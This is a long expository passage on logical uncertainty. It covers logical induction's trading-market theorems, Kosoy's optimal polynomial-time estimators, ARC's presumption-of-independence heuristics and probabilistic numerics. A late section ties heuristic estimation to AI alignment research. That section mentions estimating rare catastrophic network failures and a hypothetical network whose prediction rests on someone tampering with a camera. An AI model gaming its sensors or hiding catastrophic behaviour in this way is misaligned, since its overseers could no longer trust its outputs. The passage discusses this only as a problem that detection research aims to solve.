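Suppose the right answer is 30.1%. Its defender can always name the arrow-number sequence itself, because about 30.1% of the sentences are true in any part of it that a challenger picks out. If the candidate is 50%, the challenger names the sequence. Whatever simple class the defender then chooses, only about 30.1% of the sentences it shares with the sequence are true.

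The contest handles one sentence at a time and does not compare the probabilities of logically related sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues could not show that the probabilities converge for sentences that no proof settles. They left open whether any program could both pass the general test and approach a coherent distribution.

The difficulty was that the two algorithms learn from different things. One checks whether a list of claims is consistent, so a list with a single wrong digit fails even if it captures the frequencies well. The other counts true sentences, and it can't detect this way that two claims exclude each other. MIRI reported that the methods for one task didn't appear to help with the other.

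Logical induction removes the need to combine one method for keeping probabilities consistent with another for learning statistical patterns. It treats probabilities as prices that traders can bet against. One trader can look for inconsistent prices, such as prices for a sentence and its negation that don't sum to 1, while another tracks how often each digit appears in a number such as pi. A logical inductor must prevent both from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

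### Prices that settle

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high. The trader would make at least 20 cents a round, forever, and never risk more than 40. (To satisfy the continuity rule, this trader and the others described here would have to phase in their orders around their price thresholds.) Convergence also explains why Demski's troll fails against a logical inductor. This trader could profit from every swing the troll caused, so the swings must die out.

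The final prices form a coherent distribution. Suppose the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, but the prices settle at 30 cents for φ, 40 for ψ, and 80 for "φ or ψ". A trader can sell one share of "φ or ψ" and buy one share each of φ and ψ, gaining 10 cents. Once the proof has arrived, the two shares it bought are together worth the same as the share it owes in every open world, so it keeps the 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day.

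Demski's sampling procedure already had a coherent limit. The advance lies in what a logical inductor's prices do on the way there.

### Patterns recognised ahead of their proofs

As the example of the trader buying theorems at 40 cents showed, if a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy verifying the remarkable formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without proofs. After enough of them had checked out, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones he had no prospect of proving. The choice of the nth theorem on day n is arbitrary. The odd-numbered and even-numbered theorems are also quickly computable sequences, so the inductor learns to price two new theorems a day correctly, and by the same argument n² of them by day n.

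Logical inductors learn relations between sentences in the same way. Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no proof shows this for all inputs at once. The total price on day n of the three possible outputs on input n must approach $1 as n grows. If the total is $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each, pay out $1 when the computation finishes, and keep ten cents. A logical inductor therefore satisfies inductive coherence, and Garrabrant and colleagues extend the result to every linear inequality between truth values that a program can list quickly. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the inductor learns to give the seven sentences prices that total about $3. When evidence about one sentence changes its price, the other prices shift to keep the total near $3. The total can be right even when the inductor cannot tell which three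 sentences are true.

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer it correctly in every case. But if someone can quickly list programs that all stop, a logical inductor learns to expect each of them to stop, even when it couldn't run them to the end. If the listed programs never stop, there may be no proof that they don't. The inductor still learns not to expect the nth program to stop within f(n) steps, for any computable function f, because running the program for that long would show that it doesn't.

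A logical inductor learns to trust Peano arithmetic (PA) in a similar way. If PA is consistent, the price of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1 for every computable f. A reasoner that presumed every theory consistent until someone refuted it would do the same, but a logical inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories before anyone has found the contradictions, provided that a program can quickly list the sequence of theories. These theorems are about finite searches. As Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, they do not show that the inductor becomes certain that PA is consistent, and it never does.

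### Frequencies and calibration

The results about theorems don't help with digits of π at remote positions. Each sentence of the form "this digit is a 7" can be proved or refuted, but as far as anyone knows, no fast program can list the true ones.

A sequence of such sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences tends to p in every subsequence a trader could pick out, even using the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n then tends to p. Suppose that p is 10% but the price keeps falling to 5 cents. A trader can buy a share when this happens and wait for a proof or refutation before buying again. The sentences it bets on form a subsequence of this kind, so one in ten of its shares pays $1, and it earns an average of 5 cents a share. It may lose money at first, but its steady average gain limits its total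 loss.

So if the leading digits of the arrow numbers are pseudorandom in this sense, the price of "the leading digit is 1" tends to 30.1 cents. Like the 2015 Benford test, this result rests on an unproved assumption about the digits. The test also limited the predictor's running time, which the logical induction criterion doesn't do.

A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% probability are true. Logical inductors have a version of this property. Suppose a quick computation generates a sequence of sentences, one for each day, all provable or refutable. Among the sentences that the inductor prices at about 80 cents on their day, if the fraction that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling every such sentence at that price.

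Calibration is easy to fake. A reasoner who gives 80% to 100 claims, of which only 60 are true, can add 100 claims that it knows are true and give them 80% as well, so that 160 of the 200 are true. But a trader who can tell the two groups apart would buy the known truths and sell the others. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that no fast method of selecting sentences reveals a lasting bias in the prices, as long as the fraction of selected sentences that are true converges.

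Measured calibration doesn't always converge. "Logical Induction" gives an example in which a sequence is divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, and the parity of a single remote digit of π determines whether a whole block is true. Someone who can't compute the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But the latest block always contains about 90% of the sentences so far, so at the end of each block, either about 90% or more of all the sentences are true, or about 10% or fewer. Anyone who checked calibration at that point would conclude that 50% was a terrible estimate.

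Garrabrant and colleagues deal with such cases by requiring the right frequency only on sentences spaced widely enough that each is proved or refuted before the next comes up. Under this weaker definition of pseudorandomness, the prices in the block example do tend to 50 cents. They also prove that any bias disappears on subsequences where the inductor can learn each answer before making the next prediction. This seems about as much as one could ask for, because a reasoner that makes another billion guesses before getting any feedback can't use that feedback to improve them.

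### Sentences that no proof settles

If the theory neither proves nor refutes φ, the final price of φ lies strictly between $0 and $1. The trader that buys another share each time the price halves keeps the price from falling to $0, and the same strategy applied to "not φ" keeps the price of φ from reaching $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a theorem about infinite lists of axioms, such as those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the usual foundation of modern mathematics. If a program can produce the list, and the list is consistent with what the logical inductor already accepts, then the limiting probability that the first n axioms all hold stays above the same positive number for every n. Assuming ZFC is consistent, an inductor that starts with only the rules of logic therefore can't end up giving each ZFC axiom an independent 50% chance, because the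 probability that the first n all hold would then approach 0 as n grows.

They also give a lower bound for single sentences. If the theory doesn't refute φ, its final price in dollars is at least

C × 2^(−k),

where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant for that inductor. So simpler sentences get more protection, as they do in Eisenstat's untrollable prior. For a sentence with a shortest program of 300 bits, the bound is C divided by a number with 91 digits, which rules out very little besides 0 itself.

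### Knowing its own prices

Peano arithmetic can describe the program that sets the market's prices, so the market also sells shares in claims about its own prices. Let Bₙ be the sentence "φₙ costs between 60 and 70 cents on day n". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Bₙ on day n tends to $1 on days when Bₙ is true and to $0 on days when it is false, except when φₙ costs almost exactly 60 or 70 cents.

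This is not trivial, even though the inductor sets both prices, because the definition of a market does not require the price of Bₙ to reflect the actual price of φₙ. Traders bring the two into agreement, since their orders may depend on any of the day's prices. If φₙ costs 65 cents and Bₙ costs 40, a trader buys Bₙ and waits for the deductive process to verify it by working through the market's program.

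The exception near the boundaries prevents a paradox. The price of the sentence "I cost less than 80 cents today" tends to 80 cents, for the same reason that the price of the 50-cent version tends to 50 cents. By the result on bias, the fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%, and no fast method can profit from telling the true ones from the false ones.

### Trusting its future prices

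A detective who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should already be convinced today. Ordinary probability theory guarantees this when beliefs change because of new observations. Garrabrant and colleagues prove something similar for when they change because of further thinking. As n grows, the price of φₙ on day n approaches the inductor's expectation, on that day, of the price φₙ will have on a chosen later day.

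A bundle of shares can pay out approximately what φ will cost on a later day, which no single share can do. Take a hundredth of a share in each of the sentences "φ will cost more than 0 cents on that day", "more than 1 cent", and so on up to "more than 99 cents". If φ then costs 72.5 cents, 73 of these sentences are true and the bundle is worth 73 cents. Today's price for the bundle is therefore the inductor's estimate of φ's future price. If φ costs 40 cents today and the bundle costs 60, a trader can buy φ, sell the bundle and have 20 cents left over. On the later day, the trader can sell φ for about as much as it owes on the bundle.

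A reasoner could meet this condition without trusting itself. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine one that gives φ a 50% chance today. It expects to compute later whether φ is true, but then to assign φ a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its future probability is 50% on average, which matches today's probability, but it would be foolish to rely on that future belief because it expects the belief to be wrong.

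The self-trust theorem is roughly that if a logical inductor supposes it will later give a sentence φ a probability above p, it must now give φ a probability of at least p on that supposition.

To see how a trader could enforce this, let A be the sentence "φ will cost more than 90 cents on that day". Suppose that "φ and A" costs 30 cents today and A costs 50 cents, so the probability of φ given A is 60%. The trader buys a share of "φ and A" for 30 cents and sells nine-tenths of a share of A for 45 cents, keeping 15 cents. If A is false, neither share pays anything. If A is true, the trader owes 90 cents on A, which it covers by selling a share of φ on the later day for more than 90 cents. If φ is also true, the trader owes $1 on that share, but "φ and A" pays it $1. The trader therefore keeps at least 15 cents in every case.

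The word "roughly" is needed because of sentences such as "I will cost 90 cents or less on that day". If this sentence will cost more than 90 cents, it must be false, so a reasoner who supposes that it will shouldn't trust its future price. The trade also fails, because the price will be extremely close to 90 cents and a trader can't switch abruptly from selling nothing at 90 cents to selling a full share just above it. The theorem therefore uses a blurred threshold, which gives today's inductor only approximate knowledge of its future price.

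Formal theories can't trust themselves even this much. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA would be inconsistent if it could prove "if PA proves φ, then φ is true" for every φ, including "0=1". A logical inductor avoids this problem because its self-trust is probabilistic and only approximate.

### The list of 17

Garrabrant and colleagues set their results against the 17 properties they had collected from earlier writers. They claim the first 12.

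| | What a good reasoner should do | Does a logical inductor do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have probabilities that a program can calculate | Yes, by design |
| 2 | Approach a coherent distribution | Yes |
| 3 | Be roughly coherent before then | Eventually |
| 4 | Follow frequencies when it knows nothing better | Eventually |
| 5 | Be well calibrated | Eventually, if frequencies converge |
| 6 | Avoid certainty without proof | In the limit |
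| 7 | Give a positive probability to every consistent theory that a program can list | In the limit |
| 8 | Predict data at least as well as Solomonoff induction, given unlimited time | In the limit, up to a constant factor |
| 9 | Have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' rule | Eventually |
| 10 | Know what it believes | Eventually |
| 11 | Trust its future beliefs | Eventually |
| 12 | Resist Dutch books in practice | Yes, by design |
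| 13 | Approach certainty in a general claim as it sees all the instances | No |
| 14 | Run efficiently | No |
| 15 | Direct its thinking to the questions that matter for a decision | No |
| 16 | Give sensible answers to "what if" questions with impossible premises | Unclear |
| 17 | Count old evidence in favour of a new theory | Unclear |

Number 13 is the Gaifman condition, restricted to claims like Goldbach's conjecture. No program can satisfy it together with numbers 1 and 2. For example, a logical inductor comes to believe every instance of "No proof in PA ends in 0=1", but PA can't prove the general claim, so the claim's final price stays below $1. This failure matters less than it may seem to, because a reasoner relying on PA in a particular calculation needs only the claim about proofs up to some length, and a logical inductor learns to believe those claims. It remains uncertain about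 the general claim, which also rules out peculiar completions of PA that PA's theorems can never exclude.

The failures on numbers 14 and 15 matter more to anyone who wants to use the theory. The algorithm is far too slow to run, and it can't concentrate on one question. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it doesn't "think about what to think about". Savage's bettor wanted to know whether a remote digit of π was worth computing. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to the digit's possible values, but it can't estimate whether another hour of computation would be worthwhile.

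Number 16 is hard to judge because working out what would follow if a proven theorem were false means dividing one price close to 0 by another. The test case for number 17 is still Mercury's orbit. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether a logical inductor would make good use of such evidence.

### No guarantee for any particular day

Most of the "eventually" entries have the same form. For any margin of error, there is some day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n stays within that margin. The theorems put no upper limit on N. Garrabrant and colleagues call such learning "timely" because the prices can become accurate long before the proofs arrive. Even so, the prices may take longer to become accurate than anyone could wait.

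"Logical Induction" also proves that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. One could set every price on day 23 to zero, including that of "1+1=2", and it would still be a logical inductor. Roughly, this is because a trader can make only a finite amount on any one day, and exploitation requires unlimited gains.

A finite record therefore cannot show whether a reasoner is a logical inductor. A reasoner whose prices have been absurd for a billion days could still be one, if its prices match a logical inductor's from the next day on, and a reasoner whose prices have been sensible for that long could fail to be one by producing nonsense from then on. This makes logical induction an odd standard to apply to an actual reasoner, since no observation can confirm or refute that the reasoner meets it.

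Early prices can be very strange even without sabotage. Garrabrant and colleagues consider an inductor that hasn't yet learned how "and" applies to two particular sentences, φ and ψ. On day 17 it might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second gives φ a probability of 1,200% if ψ is true. Their definition caps such probabilities at 100%. An inductor might also be completely certain for a while, wrongly, that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four.

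Mercier and colleagues' objection to limit-computable beliefs, that they lack a rate of convergence, is therefore also a strong objection to logical induction. Without a rate, the error in today's price is unknown. Logical induction does constrain the whole sequence of prices and not just the final price of each sentence, but this doesn't solve the problem because the constraint still holds only in the limit.

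A better reply is that the particular algorithm Garrabrant and his co-authors built limits how long a given trader can keep profiting from the same mistake. But the limit is enormous even for a trader near the top of the trading firm's list, so it is of little practical use.

Garrabrant and colleagues accept that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well their algorithm meets the properties that hold only asymptotically. Their results are most convincing as evidence that these properties are compatible. They prove that one program can respect logical relations, learn frequencies and hold accurate beliefs about itself, which wasn't clear before 2016.

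Logical inductors are much less helpful with the opening question of *Logical Induction*, how much Zhang's theorem about gaps between primes should have raised confidence in the twin prime conjecture. The criterion permits any probability for the conjecture on the day after Zhang's proof, even a lower one than the day before. The algorithm would produce a definite number if anyone could run it for long enough. But Garrabrant and colleagues admit that how it updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and they leave room for a more principled account of how a single new theorem should change them.

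## Estimating what a computation will output without running it

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, but nobody can say when any particular probability will become accurate. Someone who wants to know how often one program fails needs only that estimate, but needs it soon. Several researchers have therefore stopped trying to assign probabilities to every sentence and instead look for good estimates of particular quantities.

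*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend who is plainly guessing claims that the number is composite (not prime) and offers 10 to 1. Testing a seven-digit number for primality is too much mental arithmetic for most people, but they can estimate the chance that it is prime from easier facts. About 1 in 15.8 numbers of this size is prime, because the natural logarithm of 7,614,829 is about 15.8. The number is odd, which doubles the chance. It isn't divisible by 3 or by 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4. The number therefore has about a 24% chance of being prime (Kosoy rounds along the way and gets 22%). The bet is worth taking, since at 10 to 1 the chance only needs to be above 1 in 11.

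One would then lose, because 7,614,829 is 271 × 28,099. The 24% was still a good estimate, because about 24% of numbers of this size that pass the same checks are prime. On Kosoy's approach, a probability is good if the method that produced it does well on average over a class of questions.

This works for questions that someone can settle in a predictable time. Kosoy contrasts the number plate with the claim that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors). A bet on that claim might never pay out, and Kosoy finds it much less clear that such a claim has a meaningful probability.

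### The best guess a fast program can make

Kosoy's definition needs a distribution of questions for each stage k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, such as "is x prime?" for a random x with k digits. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that reads k and x and outputs a number in time polynomial in k. Its error at stage k is the average of

(P(x) − f(x))²

over the questions of that stage. P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

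error of P ≤ error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and every other fraction of this kind.

Squaring the error favors programs that output calibrated probabilities. If 24% of the answers are yes and no fast program can tell which, a program that always outputs q has an average squared error of 0.24(1 − q)² + 0.76q². This is smallest at q = 0.24, where it is about 0.18. Always answering 0 gives 0.24, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

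The right estimate depends on what fast programs can do. Primality is a poor example for a computer, since mathematicians found a polynomial-time test for it in 2002 and an optimal estimator can run that test. One-way functions, by contrast, are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that they exist. If so, there are yes-or-no questions about the hidden input that no fast program answers noticeably better than a coin toss, and Kosoy proves that the constant answer 1/2 is optimal for them.

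A close parallel in ordinary probability theory is the conditional expectation, which has the smallest average squared error of all guesses that depend only on the information revealed. If someone rolls a die and reveals only whether the result is even or odd, the conditional expectation is 4 for even (the average of 2, 4 and 6) and 3 for odd (the average of 1, 3 and 5). Kosoy replaces the requirement that the guess depend only on the revealed information with the requirement that a fast program can calculate it.

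The parallel goes further because fast programs can't predict the errors of an optimal estimator. Take any fast program S, and let c be the average of (f − P) × S. If c is above 0, the program P + tS does better than P for small t, since it lowers the average squared error by

2tc − t² × (average of S²).

The best choice of t saves c² divided by the average of S². Since P is optimal, this saving must be negligible, so c must be negligible too.

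This implies that P is calibrated. Let S be 1 when P outputs something between 0.75 and 0.85, and 0 otherwise. If P's outputs in this range were too high or too low on average, S would predict the error. So the answer is yes for about 80% of these questions, provided that they aren't too rare. Kosoy also proves that adding the estimates for two exclusive claims gives an estimate for "A or B", and that multiplying the estimates for two claims gives an estimate for "A and B" in a case where knowing the answer to one doesn't help a fast program with the other. To estimate A given B, one can divide the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B, or find an optimal estimator for the questions where B holds. Both methods give nearly the same result.

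An odd consequence of the last of these is that the estimate of A given B is well defined even when B is false, provided it is hard enough to tell that B is false. Kosoy presents this as a way to ask "what if" questions that are meaningless in classical mathematics, where an impossible premise implies everything. Garrabrant and colleagues had marked such questions "unclear" for logical inductors.

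### Which problems have an optimal estimator

Showing that a particular program is optimal requires proving that no fast program beats it, and complexity theorists have found proofs of that kind very difficult. Kosoy instead gives two general existence theorems, which use a looser standard for how small ε must be.

One theorem covers every problem but allows the estimator a short advice string for each stage. The advice is the best short program for that stage, and the construction largely avoids the problem of finding it. Finding it may take an enormous amount of computation, and for some problems no program can do so.

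The other theorem needs no such help if a fast program can generate questions together with their answers. For example, nobody knows a fast way to factor a product of two large random primes, but a program can quickly choose two primes, multiply them, and record whether the smaller one leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Kosoy's estimator collects a batch of these solved examples, tries every program up to some short length on them, and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error. It then runs that program on the new question. This is much like training a machine learning model, except that the estimator searches through all short programs.

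Some problems have no optimal estimator, and a version of the question that opened this subject appears to be one of them. Suppose that stage k has only one question, "is digit number 10ᵏ of π odd?". At every stage, either the estimator that always outputs 1 or the one that always outputs 0 is exactly right. An optimal estimator can't do noticeably worse than either, so it must be nearly perfect at every stage. As far as anyone knows, no fast program can do that, and if none can, no estimator is optimal for this problem. The sensible answer of 50% doesn't meet the definition, because its error is 1/4 at every stage.

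If the question at stage k is about a digit at a random position between 10ᵏ and 10ᵏ⁺¹, both simple rivals are wrong about half the time, and an estimate of 50% may well be optimal. Kosoy's theory can therefore justify 50% for a randomly chosen remote digit, but not for each digit in a fixed list. Logical induction justifies 50% for the list if the digits are pseudorandom.

### Treating quantities as independent until an argument connects them

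Kosoy's definition scores an estimate by its average error, whatever method produced it. But mathematicians often have reasons for an estimate, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu try to make such reasons precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions.

Their central rule is to estimate the chance that A and B are both true by multiplying the chance of each, if we know nothing about how A and B are related. They call this the presumption of independence and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with an earlier statement of it.

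Twin primes are the standard example. A random number up to N is prime with a chance of about 1/ln N, and so is the number two above it. If we treat the two events as independent, both happen with a chance of 1/(ln N)², so there should be about

N/(ln N)²

pairs of twin primes below N. This grows without limit, which suggests that the twin prime conjecture is true.

Then somebody points out that if x is odd, so is x + 2. Under independence, both would be odd a quarter of the time, but they are actually both odd half the time, so the estimate must double. Divisibility by 3 works the other way. Independence gives a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that 3 divides neither number. In fact x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which happens a third of the time, so we multiply the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any odd prime p the factor is

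(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²,

or 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7. The factors quickly approach 1, and together with the 2 they multiply to about 1.32. The corrected estimate is therefore about 1.32 × N/(ln N)².

For N = 1,000,000, the first formula gives about 5,200 pairs and the corrected one about 6,900. The true number is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap arises because the formula assumes primes are as rare throughout the range as they are near a million. Letting the chance vary with x raises the corrected estimate to about 8,250, within about 1% of the true number. No proof supports this estimate, and mathematicians haven't even proved that there are infinitely many pairs.

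Without the correction for divisibility, the same reasoning would imply that infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime, which is false because one of them is always even. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of doubt about a heuristic estimate. The estimate may be off by chance, as when a short range happens to contain no twin primes, or someone may notice a connection that changes it completely. Their probabilities measure only the first kind of doubt, so they differ from a gambler's probabilities, and an estimate of 100% can still be wrong and open to revision.

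Fermat's last theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ in positive whole numbers, illustrates both kinds of revision. For n = 4, treating the relevant events as independent gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%. Noticing that any solution can be scaled up to make others lowers it to 1.4%, and two further arguments about how fourth powers are distributed raise it to 1.7% and then 2.2%.

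For n = 3, the same method predicts infinitely many solutions with probability 1. About three solutions are expected among numbers up to a million, but a search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The real reason there are none is an identity that would turn any solution into a larger one. A careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This algebraic observation is much easier than proving Fermat's theorem, and it changes the estimated probability of infinitely many solutions from 1 to 0.

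Heuristic arguments of this kind have a decent record. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, while counting under independence predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies refuted Euler in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481. (The heuristic argument is easy to admire in hindsight, of course.)

### What a heuristic estimator should satisfy

A proof checker is a program that reads a claim and a supposed proof, and either accepts the proof or remains undecided. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for heuristic arguments. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity X and any number of arguments, and always returns a best guess. They propose six conditions:

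- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- If someone can prove that X is at least 0, some argument keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Neither does repeating the arguments or changing their order.
- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

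The conditions about irrelevance and independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "connects". Even so, the list rules out some natural ideas, such as guessing the midpoint of the best upper and lower bounds one can prove. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing else is provable, this method guesses 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These guesses total 2, although the four products must total 1.

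In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. Their best attempt works on circuits, which are computations made of simple steps called gates. The crudest method treats the inputs of every gate as independent. For a small circuit with three random input bits, it estimates a 47% chance that the output is 1, but the true chance is 25%. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

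A better method, which Christiano and colleagues call cumulant propagation, also tracks how the intermediate values vary together. If z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplying the means gives an estimate of 0 × 0 = 0 for z², but the true average is 1. Tracking covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together, corrects this. Cumulants extend the idea to larger groups. The cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of the average of XYZ that their means and covariances don't account for. A large circuit has too many cumulants to track them all, so the method uses an "argument", which is a list of the ones worth tracking, and sets the rest to 0.

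Setting unknown cumulants to 0 can produce nonsense. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the covariance of X with Y is 0.9, as is that of Y with Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z, the method assumes 0, and its estimate of the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

A square can't be negative. In this case a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. But for larger groups of quantities, Christiano and colleagues don't know of a repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing each negative estimate with 0 throws away information and breaks the second condition. Cumulant propagation therefore meets every condition on the list except respect for proofs.

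Even an ideal estimator could be manipulated, for the same reason that Demski's troll succeeds. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, each 1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. Someone who shows the estimator only the terms that equal 1 can push the estimate to about 500 when the true total is near 0. An opponent who points out the negative terms doesn't always fix this. If a third of the terms are 2 and the rest are −1, each argument for a high total moves the estimate twice as far as each argument for a low one. Christiano and colleagues conclude that a reasoner who receives arguments from an untrusted source has to consider how that source chose them, which a heuristic estimator can't do by itself.

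A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), explores the further condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This is a goal for heuristic estimators, whereas optimal polynomial-time estimators have a similar property by definition.

### Does everything in mathematics happen for a reason?

The presumption of independence is reliable only if mathematics contains no enormous coincidences. For example, a heuristic estimator that had seen the counting argument for twin primes would assign probability 0 to there being only finitely many of them. If there were only finitely many, would there have to be an overlooked argument that explained why?

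Christiano and colleagues call a sentence heuristically implausible if some set of arguments can push its probability below any positive threshold and no further arguments can bring it back up. An estimator is sound if no true sentence is heuristically implausible. They conjecture that some estimator that works by deduction, rather than by generalising from examples, is sound. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* calls the underlying idea the no-coincidence principle, and states it informally as the claim that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it.

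This is a strong claim because it implies that for every true general claim that a program can check case by case, there is an argument that makes the later instances extremely likely. A 99% chance for each instance would not be enough. If the instances were independent, the chance that the first 1,000 were all true would be about 1 in 23,000, and the chance that infinitely many were all true would be 0.

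In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Many decades later, mathematicians found a heuristic explanation. Primes and their powers, counted together in a suitable way, should split evenly between the two remainders. But the square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have explained most well-studied patterns of this kind. After sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures.

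They warn against taking that figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard. The conjecture is also hard to refute, because anyone faced with an unexplained pattern can say that mathematicians haven't looked hard enough. The hardest cases for it are claims that a strong set of axioms is consistent. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost surely would. Christiano and colleagues suggest possible counterarguments but leave the matter open.

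A logical inductor is trivially sound because it never gives a probability of 0 to a sentence that its theory can't refute. It therefore allows for every coincidence without explaining any. Soundness is also trivial for claims about finite computations, because one can always check every input. But a circuit with 100 input bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and a proof that checks them one by one leaves as many apparent coincidences as before. Christiano and colleagues therefore want the explanation to be short as well, but have no settled measure of how short it should be.

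### From prime numbers to neural networks

ARC's interest in this comes from machine learning. Developers mostly learn what a neural network does by running it on examples, which works badly for rare events. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. Determining by sampling whether a circuit produces a given output with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ or 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but a heuristic argument about the circuit's structure might do so quickly.

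Christiano and colleagues hope to use this approach to estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic failures, and perhaps to train networks to fail this way less often. They also hope to find out why a network makes a prediction. For example, a network might predict that a camera will show a smiling person either because a smiling person will be in the room or because somebody will tamper with the camera. The prediction is the same in both cases, but an explanation of how the network reached it could distinguish them.

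In 2025 ARC narrowed its goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the new goal as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows, which is more concrete and easier to test than the earlier aims. It calls a partly formal version of the belief behind this programme the "matching sampling principle".

The clearest result so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before. The networks tested had four hidden layers of 256 units, with random weights, and each unit output 0 if its sum was negative. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output over random inputs, given its weights. The new algorithms use versions of cumulant propagation and draw no samples.

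The algorithms had a smaller mean squared error than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The squared error of sampling falls in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so sampling would need over 100 times as much computation to match them in those cases. The algorithms also estimated the chance of extreme outputs, and their advantage over sampling grew as those outputs became rarer, which is the property that matters most for catastrophic failures.

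For any fixed number of layers, the algorithms are theoretically guaranteed to beat sampling once the layers are wide enough. Width helps because each unit adds up many weakly related signals, and such sums are close to a normal distribution, for which every cumulant beyond the covariances is 0. The algorithms perform less well as layers are added.

This is progress on the 2022 proposal, which reported no experiments. But random weights are the easiest case for the presumption of independence, because they have no structure to overlook. Training creates structure in a network, and the behaviour that worries ARC would come from that structure. An estimator for a trained network would need arguments that describe the structure, and success on random networks doesn't show that anyone can find them. The test networks are also much smaller than a large language model, with about 200,000 weights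 between their hidden layers compared with billions.

ARC has since launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks. In the longer term, it plans to find explanations of what a network does and use them to detect and correct misaligned behaviour. In *returning to arc*, the organisation's executive director calls this "an ambitious bet".

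### Error bars for ordinary calculations

Probabilistic numerics, already in practical use, is one way to put probabilities on the results of computations. It treats a numerical calculation as a series of observations and uses ordinary conditioning to estimate the uncalculated part.

Suppose that we want the area under a curve between 0 and 1, and each height takes an hour of computer time. We have the formula for the curve, so our uncertainty about the area is entirely logical. We could nevertheless assume in advance that the curve wanders like Brownian motion, the path of a particle knocked about at random, with a variance that grows by 1 per unit of distance. After we calculate the heights at the ends of n equal intervals, conditioning gives a normal distribution for the area. Its mean is the answer from the trapezium rule, which joins the points with straight lines, and its standard deviation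 is

1/(n√12).

With 10 intervals this is about 0.029, and with 100 it is about 0.0029.

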